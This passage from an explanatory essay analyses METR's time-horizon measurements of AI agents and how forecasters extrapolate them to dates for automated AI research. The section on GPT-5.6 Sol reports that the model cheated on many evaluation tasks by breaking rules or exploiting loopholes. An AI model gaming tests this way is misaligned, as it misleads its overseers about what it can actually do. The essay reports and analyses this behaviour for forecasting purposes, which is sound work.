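so the slope is 1.386/3.42 = 0.41 per doubling. A success rate of 90% requires ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.197. Dividing by the slope gives 5.4 doublings below the 50% horizon, and

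289/2<sup>5.4</sup> ≈ 7 minutes.

A model that completes tasks of nearly five hours half the time would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would fall short of 99%.

Finally, METR estimates the error by repeating the fit on 10,000 artificial datasets. It builds each one by drawing task families at random from the real set, allowing repeats, then drawing tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval, which for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. A draw with harder tasks lowers every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident about the trend across models than about any one model's value.

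### How reliability falls with length

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by h:

p = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

In Ord's constant-failure-rate model, setting the success rate p to 0.8 gives a task length of t = h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or 0.32h, where h is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon for any agent.

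Ord's model would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure is 27 minutes, only 9% of the 50% horizon. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested came closer to Ord's prediction, with 80% horizons that were 17% to 25% of their 50% horizons. The curves also differ on long tasks. For a 20-hour task, METR's fit for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of about 30%, while Ord's model with the same 50% horizon gives 6%.

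The measured curve is probably flatter because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same failure rate, as in Ord's model, GPT-5 would succeed in all six of six runs on at most about one task in fifteen. Ord's assumption could still hold within each task if every task had its own failure rate.

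In automated research, an agent can often retry a failed task, so it matters whether its failures are random or consistent. If it failed at random half the time and a computer could recognise a good answer, five attempts would yield at least one success 97% of the time. But retrying doesn't help with the kinds of task the agent always fails. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show how many of an agent's failures are of each kind.

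METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

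This also makes the seven-minute figure for Opus 4.5 less reliable. Both 7 and 27 minutes lie in the flat stretch, where the model's success rate should hardly change, so the logistic curve can't place the 90% point with any precision. For a forecaster who needs high reliability, actual success rates on short tasks are a better guide than the formula's estimates.

### The series from GPT-4 onwards

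In January 2026, METR moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could exploit a loophole. The new set has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also switched to different software for running the tests.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation it used for fitting, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. If such a penalty makes the curve too flat for a model that passes most tasks, the 50% point moves to longer tasks. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate the correction, so those for the newest models of the time are probably somewhat high.

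| Model | Released | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
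| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | January 2026, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | March 2026, after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | 13–11,400 hours for the middle value | June 2026, not robust |

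The rise in time horizons is far larger than any plausible error in the individual estimates, but those errors are substantial. Changing the task suite cut GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty from the old ones, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The evaluation software also affected the results, though some of the difference between versions is chance variation between runs. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

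METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR discards failed human attempts, which made up 272 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the tasks are longer than their ratings, and the horizons of agents that complete them are underestimated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

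ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which could distort comparisons between early and recent models.

### Where the suite runs out

To find an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that it usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally, although she works at METR and considers its software tests among the best available. In January, she had guessed that the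 longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

The long tasks also have the weakest human timings. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR measured how long people took on only 5 and relied on estimates for the other 26. The added tasks helped at first, lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But in a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

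Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to time. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in the original study, and many attempts would fail. Estimating the times would be cheaper, but the horizon would then depend partly on someone's guess about how long such tasks take people.

The 80% horizon stays within the suite's range for longer because it falls on shorter tasks. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026), which mainly argues that agents do far worse on real work inside AI companies, gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. 80% horizons are therefore more useful for comparing the newest models, although they too depend on a curve fitted to the whole suite.

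On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The longer tasks raise the maximum task length that can be measured, but their lengths are estimates, so the weakness in the human timings remains.

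### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of scaffold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. The horizon turned out to depend almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol had broken the rules or exploited a loophole. R&D World reports the results:

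- Counting those runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gives 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The differences are this large because few tasks in the suite are long enough to challenge Sol. Counting a cheating run on one of those tasks as a failure makes the fitted curve drop to 50% near that task's length, while counting it as a success leaves so few failures on long tasks that the formula puts the 50% point far beyond them. The longest task in the original suite was 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is far outside the range that was tested. Removing the cheating runs leaves too few results on long tasks to determine the curve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the discarded attempts came from some of the most informative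 tasks.

Scoring cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Scoring cheating as success probably overstates it. Leaving the runs out also overstates it if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck. METR considers none of the three values robust.

The strict rule, which gives no credit for exploiting loopholes, is the best justified for forecasting when AI could do AI research autonomously. An agent that gets a high score through a loophole has not improved a training method, and a company that left it unsupervised would end up with a worse model than its scores suggested. Under this rule, however, the horizon depends on willingness to follow instructions as well as ability. Sol's horizon is roughly level with that of Opus 4.6 and below that of Mythos Preview, but a modest change in Sol's behaviour could raise it several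 times over without any gain in skill.

### What the tasks leave out of AI research

The suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task has clear instructions and requires no knowledge of an earlier project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

People who know a project can complete tasks in it much faster than people who don't. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real coding tasks from METR's own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success was in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Researchers at an AI company usually work on code and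 experiments they know well, so an agent with a five-hour horizon can't be expected to save them five hours at a time.

METR's tasks also lack other features of research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: none of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. All three matter when developers train large models, because teams compete for the same chips and one careless setting can waste a long training run. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

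Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, so the growth in time horizons isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. But a computer could score all of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly agents are improving at work that takes judgement to assess. In later tests, METR found that agents' results were substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

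Kwa and colleagues also examined how agents fail, using 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4, though its failures were on harder tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research also gave up too early.

A horizon can also understate what agents can do in research that can be split into many small tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. ASI-Arch's search for new architectures was similar, since each candidate was a fairly short job with its own score. An agent with a horizon of a few hours could run such a search for weeks and find a better design. But it would need a long horizon for work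 in which each result changes what to do next, such as finding out why a training method works in small models but fails in large ones.

In its November update, METR tried to test judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, a task that is part of METR's own research, and that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both results depend on human judges, and usefulness to an expert team is a demanding standard. Even so, designing a good evaluation is closer to choosing a research direction than fixing a bug is, even a bug that takes a long time to fix.

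## Turning the task-length trend into a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any given length:

date = start + doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon / present horizon)

The number of doublings needed to reach a target horizon is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. Starting from 16 hours, a work month of 167 hours is log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) = 3.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a work month after 13.5 months, around the start of May 2027. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away, so at the same rate the horizon reaches it in July 2028.

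These targets are in working hours because METR measures how long people spend on a task. A calendar month has 730 hours, so a forecaster who used calendar hours instead would overestimate the number of doublings needed by 2.1.

The table shows the same calculation for three doubling times and for both the 50% and 80% horizons, starting from mid-March 2026. The dates only illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts of when AI will do research autonomously.

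| Present horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | Work month | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 16 hours at 50% | Work year | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | Work month | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | Work year | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

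The starting values are rough. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting the 80% rows from Naam's figure of about 4 hours would make their dates about six weeks earlier.

The horizon METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in June doesn't show which column is right. The three doubling times imply 50% horizons of about 36, 29 and 22 hours by then. METR's strict scoring gave 11.3 hours, below all three, and leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, above all three. By 20 November, when METR published its latest update, the projected horizons were about 110, 66 and 36 hours. Reliable measurements on tasks of one to three working weeks could therefore already show which column fits best.

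### Which doubling time to use

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fitting a straight line. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole series from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest rate and 17-fold at the fastest.

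The long-run figure combines old and new measurements, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and joined their old values to the new series. Those models could do only very short tasks, which differ from the software projects that determine the horizons of recent models. The figures for shorter periods avoid this problem but are based on fewer models. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

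The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original suite, it was 109 days since 2024. It fell to 89 days when METR changed the tasks, because the older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, reports doubling times fitted to data up to April 2026 of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The estimate since 2023 is almost the same as it was in January, so the models of early 2026 roughly continued that trend.

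Using the 89-day figure means assuming that whatever sped up the trend in 2024 will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the speed-up to companies putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A company can quickly raise that share from 1% to 10%, but it can't keep multiplying it by ten. The post therefore forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also thought the faster growth might be a one-time jump, which he dated to the release of o3. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years.

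The horizon has since grown much faster than Greenblatt's rate. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. At his rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about an hour by March 2026, a third of the 3.1 hours in the table. The change of task suite explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised trend and the results for new models, which had continued the fast growth since 2024.

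A doubling time of about four months is reasonable for a target as close as a work month. The long-run rate deserves more weight for distant targets, because a forecast that extends the recent pace over nine doublings is right only if that pace lasts longer than it has so far. The choice of doubling time also matters more for distant targets. At the 50% level, changing it from 89 days to seven months delays the forecast date for a work month by 14 months and for a work year by 29 months.

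Horizons may also grow more slowly on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that agents improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks, although all the tasks in that study could be scored automatically. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if Naam is right, the four-month doubling time is too short for the work a forecaster cares about.

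### How long a horizon is long enough

METR can measure how quickly the task horizon doubles, but a forecaster has to judge how long a horizon AI systems would need to autonomously improve their own architectures and training methods. Published choices for that horizon range from about a month to ten years.

One argument for a month is that it covers a meaningful piece of research work. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, compares a month of work to a new employee's first project, or to what a researcher who has just changed teams could do in that time. The post advises against extending the trend much further, because AI would by then be automating significant parts of AI research and the old rate would no longer apply.

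Greenblatt uses a one-month horizon at 80% reliability as a marker for similar reasons. He thinks AI research might start to speed up substantially around that point, and that we would learn little from longer horizons about what AI can do in practice. But he doesn't think a one-month horizon is enough for full automation. His median estimate is that automating research engineering would take about two more years, even with AI helping. Automating the rest of AI research might then take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these times to the table's February 2028 date puts full automation between spring 2030 and late summer 2031.

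Nikola Jurkovic gives another reason for a low target in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical supplement to *AI 2027*. The people METR timed often failed at long tasks, and they would have a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR scored them as it scores agents. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached a month. Jurkovic's median target for a superhuman coder was a month and a half.

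Lifland, his co-author, started from the projects that engineers at AI companies work on. He judged that an AI would need to do six-month tasks fairly consistently to take over large coding projects. He then raised the target to ten years for tasks like METR's, mainly because the benchmark gives agents clearer feedback than real projects do, and because the people whose times it uses were not top experts and didn't know the code. He acknowledged that unfamiliarity should matter less in long tasks, since people would have time to learn the code.

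Lifland allows for the difference between benchmark and real work by going from six months to ten years, which adds 4.3 doublings. A fixed allowance is enough if benchmark and real-work horizons grow at the same rate. If real-work horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the gap will eventually exceed any fixed allowance.

Until early 2026, Kokotajlo's target for the Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of three years. He then cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. The model also affected the present horizon and helped to shorten the estimated doubling time, so it made his forecast earlier in three ways. Lowering the target is justified if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, because a shorter horizon would then be enough, but that is a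 judgement the time-horizon data can't confirm.

None of these targets measures self-direction. METR gives its agents clearly stated tasks, so even a horizon of several years wouldn't show that an agent could choose what to study.

### Reliability and unreleased models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to using the 50% horizon at all. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he called 50% an arbitrary and low bar and pointed out that we have no data on horizons at 95% or 99%. An engineer who succeeded half the time would be hard to rely on, especially if someone else had to find the failures.

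A stricter standard lowers the starting horizon but doesn't necessarily slow its growth. Between 2019 and 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 7.5 months and the 50% horizon every 7 months. If both keep growing at similar rates, the stricter standard delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. In the table, that delay is 2.4 doublings, or about nine months at a four-month doubling time. Marcus's point about missing data is stronger at 99%, where nobody has measured the starting value or the growth.

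Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% reliability, although they thought human teams would score somewhat below 50% under their definition, which also requires the AI to be as fast and cheap as people. AI skills are more uneven than human ones, so they thought today's systems might need more than 90% to replace a team. They settled on 80% partly because they expected a superhuman coder to be more consistent and partly because METR publishes 80% horizons. Reliability and length are partly interchangeable, since a forecaster who wants more reliability can require a longer 80% horizon instead.

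The trend also describes models that outsiders have tested, but the event would happen inside a company before outsiders tested the model involved. Lifland and Jurkovic subtracted a median of 1.2 months to account for this delay. The table needs a smaller correction because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview.

A changing lag can also distort the doubling time. Suppose a company gradually cuts the wait between finishing a model and releasing it from seven months to one. During that period, its public models would appear to improve faster than the models it was building. If companies begin to hold models back, the public trend will look too slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 with unreleased models included, compared with 1.7 in an earlier system card. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating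 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

### When each doubling comes sooner

All the dates so far are based on exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same amount of time. Many forecasters expect growth to be superexponential even without AI speeding up research, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

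The main argument that later doublings will be easier is based on the skills that long tasks require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Long projects also require an agent to break a problem into parts, revise its plan, and notice and repair its mistakes. These skills apply at every stage of a project and carry over from one project to another. An agent that can manage a one-month project may therefore need to learn little more to manage a two-month one. Kwa and colleagues found that greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes were among the main drivers of recent gains in the horizon, which fits this argument but doesn't show that later doublings will be easier.

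A second argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that a future AI better than people at tasks of every length might have an infinite time horizon. METR measures task length by how long people take, so there might be no length at which such an AI's success rate fell below 80%. A horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so if a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The argument doesn't establish when that would happen, and it fails if even a very capable AI becomes less reliable as tasks get longer.

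Greenblatt accepts that growth in task length will probably become superexponential, but he doubts this will matter much before AI reaches one-month tasks at 80% reliability. He thinks people need much the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of several years, and that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for either. He expects AI to acquire these general skills at longer task lengths than people do. He gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as his 170-day estimate before AI reaches the one-month milestone, and put Kokotajlo's probability at about 35%.

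The simplest superexponential curve shortens each doubling by a constant fraction. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − d<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − d) months.

When d is less than 1, d<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T/(1 − d). If the first doubling takes four months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, d is 0.9 and the limit is 4/0.1 = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, so starting from March 2026, the horizon would become unbounded in July 2029.

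| Months after March 2026 | 50% horizon, doubling every 4 months | 50% horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 hours | 167 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 6,600 hours |
| 36 | 8,192 hours | 30,000 work years |
| 40 | 16,384 hours | Unbounded |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the first year because they differ by only 30% after 12 months, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. After two years, the faster curve is more than six times higher, and METR could probably see the difference if it had tasks that long. But by then the faster curve would already have passed a horizon of one work year.

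Shorter doublings alone would not prove the argument about skills, because they could also come from faster growth in compute or from AI helping with research. To separate these causes, researchers could plot the horizon against effective compute, which combines processing power with better algorithms, instead of against time. If the argument is right, the same increase in effective compute should yield more doublings at long horizons than at short ones. The choice of tasks could also make doublings look shorter. If difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, as Fithian found, models would have crossed that range unusually fast even without a general change in the growth rate.

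Success rates on individual tasks could give earlier evidence of whether the time horizon is about to become unbounded. If planning and error recovery make long tasks progressively easier, an agent's success rate should level off as tasks get longer. If it levelled off above 80%, the 80% horizon would be infinite even though the agent still failed some tasks. If the rate instead kept falling with every doubling of task length, as METR's logistic curve implies, the case for an unbounded horizon would be weaker. This test needs many more long tasks with measured human times than METR has.

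### How *AI 2027* used the method

The *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025 combined all these choices in a simulation. Its event was the arrival of a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is more demanding than the Automated Coder milestone. For each simulated future, Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon method worked as follows:

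1. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. It drew a target horizon at random from a range around the forecaster's median of ten years (Lifland) or a month and a half (Jurkovic).
3. It drew a doubling time with a median of 4.5 months.
4. It chose a growth curve. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
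5. It added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, then adjusted for unreleased models and for AI speeding up research on the way.

Both forecasters' median date was in 2027. They also ran a second model, which started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench and added time for the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland gave the second model more weight, and his overall median was 2030.

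The choice of curve had a large effect on the forecast dates. Jurkovic's target was 9.9 doublings away, which takes 45 months of exponential growth at the median doubling time or 29 months on the superexponential curve. Lifland's was 16.3 doublings away, which takes 73 months of exponential growth or 37 on the superexponential curve. Although their targets differed by a factor of more than 80, their dates are only eight months apart on the superexponential curve, compared with more than two years under exponential growth, so almost any target would give an early date on the superexponential curve.

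This was a central complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist known as titotal published in June 2025. The curve becomes unbounded after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months regardless of the starting horizon or the target, so it would reach even a trillion-year target before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026.

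Titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the 10% reduction without explaining why or allowing for error in it. To show how little the past data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

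Another criticism was that the model, run backwards, implied that AI assistance had already made AI progress 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated the effect on algorithmic progress at 3–30%. Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it didn't represent the model well. The forum user tdko had used a graph of this kind in *tdko's Shortform* to argue that GPT-5's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against superexponential growth, because the graph's line reached four hours by the end of 2025.

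A less extreme check uses the model's median settings. Before any help from AI is counted, both main curves reach an 80% horizon of a little over an hour by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 27 minutes, less than half as long. For March 2026 the curves give between an hour and a half and two hours, well below Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. Growth was therefore slower than the curves for a while and then faster, but neither result favours one curve over the other.

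Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* in December 2025. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had not explained the superexponential one well, but they now thought it deserved more than 45% probability. They defended it mainly with the arguments about general skills and infinite horizons, and agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence.

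The reply to the 15-nanosecond test was that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. On this curve, doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower point. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. If each takes 10% less time than the one before and the doubling after 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the first would take about 16 years. This removes the absurd result, but the forecast then depends on how fast doubling times shrink across the whole range.

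They traced the unrealistic past speed-ups to a bug in the code that made AI's help with research grow too quickly. Halfway to a superhuman coder, that help multiplied the speed of progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median by about nine months. Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections, including those suggested by Peter Johnson, another critic.

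The superexponential curve also matches the past slightly better than the exponential one. GPT-3, released in 2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds, which is 8.8 doublings below 15 minutes. Those doublings took about 57 months, compared with 40 on the exponential curve, at 4.5 months each, and 69 on the superexponential curve. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that a two-second horizon means much, so they give this kind of comparison little weight. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecast has to match past data.

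Titotal's criticism of the 10% reduction still has merit. Lifland tried to check the figure by estimating how hard different doublings would be, without first seeing what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no better curve that was equally simple, so the team kept the existing one for its next model, with each doubling taking a median of 8% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes unbounded after 40 months with a 10% reduction, 50 months with 8%, and 80 months with 5%.

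## Working out how uncertain the date is

Every input to the trend calculation contains some error, and a forecaster can convert most of these errors into months. For the present horizon and the target horizon, the conversion is

range in months = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(highest value / lowest value).

The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. That is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months if each doubling takes four months. The table converts other errors the same way.

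| Source of error | Lowest and highest values | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error for Mythos Preview | 8.5 and 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 |
| Systematic error in the human times | Horizons 2.3 times too long or too short | 2.4 | 10 |
| Choice of 80% or 50% success for Mythos Preview | 3.1 and 16 hours | 2.4 | 9 |
| Scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs | 11.3 and over 270 hours | At least 4.6 | At least 18 |
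| Choice of target horizon | One work month and ten work years | 6.9 | 28 |

Adding up the last column would overstate the uncertainty, because several rows concern the same quantity, the present horizon, and the errors are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. A forecaster who starts from Mythos Preview can also ignore the dispute about Sol, at least until another leading model cheats as often as Sol.

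The choice of target task length matters most, and better measurement of today's agents would do little to settle it. The right target could be less than a month. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra points out that people usually divide year-long software projects into smaller pieces. If all such projects divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely might take two months. Including 80 hours as a possible target widens the range to 8.0 doublings, or 32 months.

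### Why errors in the doubling time grow

An error in the present horizon or the target shifts the date by the same number of months however far away the target is, but an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. If the true doubling time is five months instead of four, a forecast starting from a 16-hour horizon will be 3.4 months too early for a target of one work month, 7 months too early for one work year and 10 months too early for ten work years.

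Errors in the number of doublings needed and in the time per doubling also multiply. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by only a few months on the recent trend but by about a year on the long-run trend, where doublings are slower.

A mistake in measuring one model can cause errors in both the present horizon and the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster estimated the doubling time from just two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour, and Mythos Preview 13 months later. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the doubling time was 4.2 months and a horizon of one work year is 33 months away. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was 2.2 months and a work year is 12 months away. The dates are 21 months apart, nearly twice the 11 months in the table, because a longer present horizon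 both shortens the distance to the target and speeds up the estimated trend. METR fits its trend to more models, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

### Drawing all the inputs at once

To combine the errors, a forecaster can run a simulation that draws every input at random, calculates a date and repeats this many thousands of times. A simple version uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. A value twice the median is then as likely as a value half the median. The simulation starts in mid-March 2026 and has four steps:

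1. Draw the present 50% horizon, with 95% of draws between 8.5 and 55 hours and a median of 22 hours.
2. Draw the doubling time, with 95% of draws between 2.3 and 7 months and a median of 4 months.
3. Draw the target, with 95% of draws between one work month and ten work years and a median of 11 work months.
4. Multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target.

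These ranges are assumptions, but they roughly cover the published values. The simulation also assumes steady exponential growth and leaves out any deliberate pause and AI's help with research.

| | 5% of dates fall before | Median | 5% of dates fall after |
|---|---|---|---|
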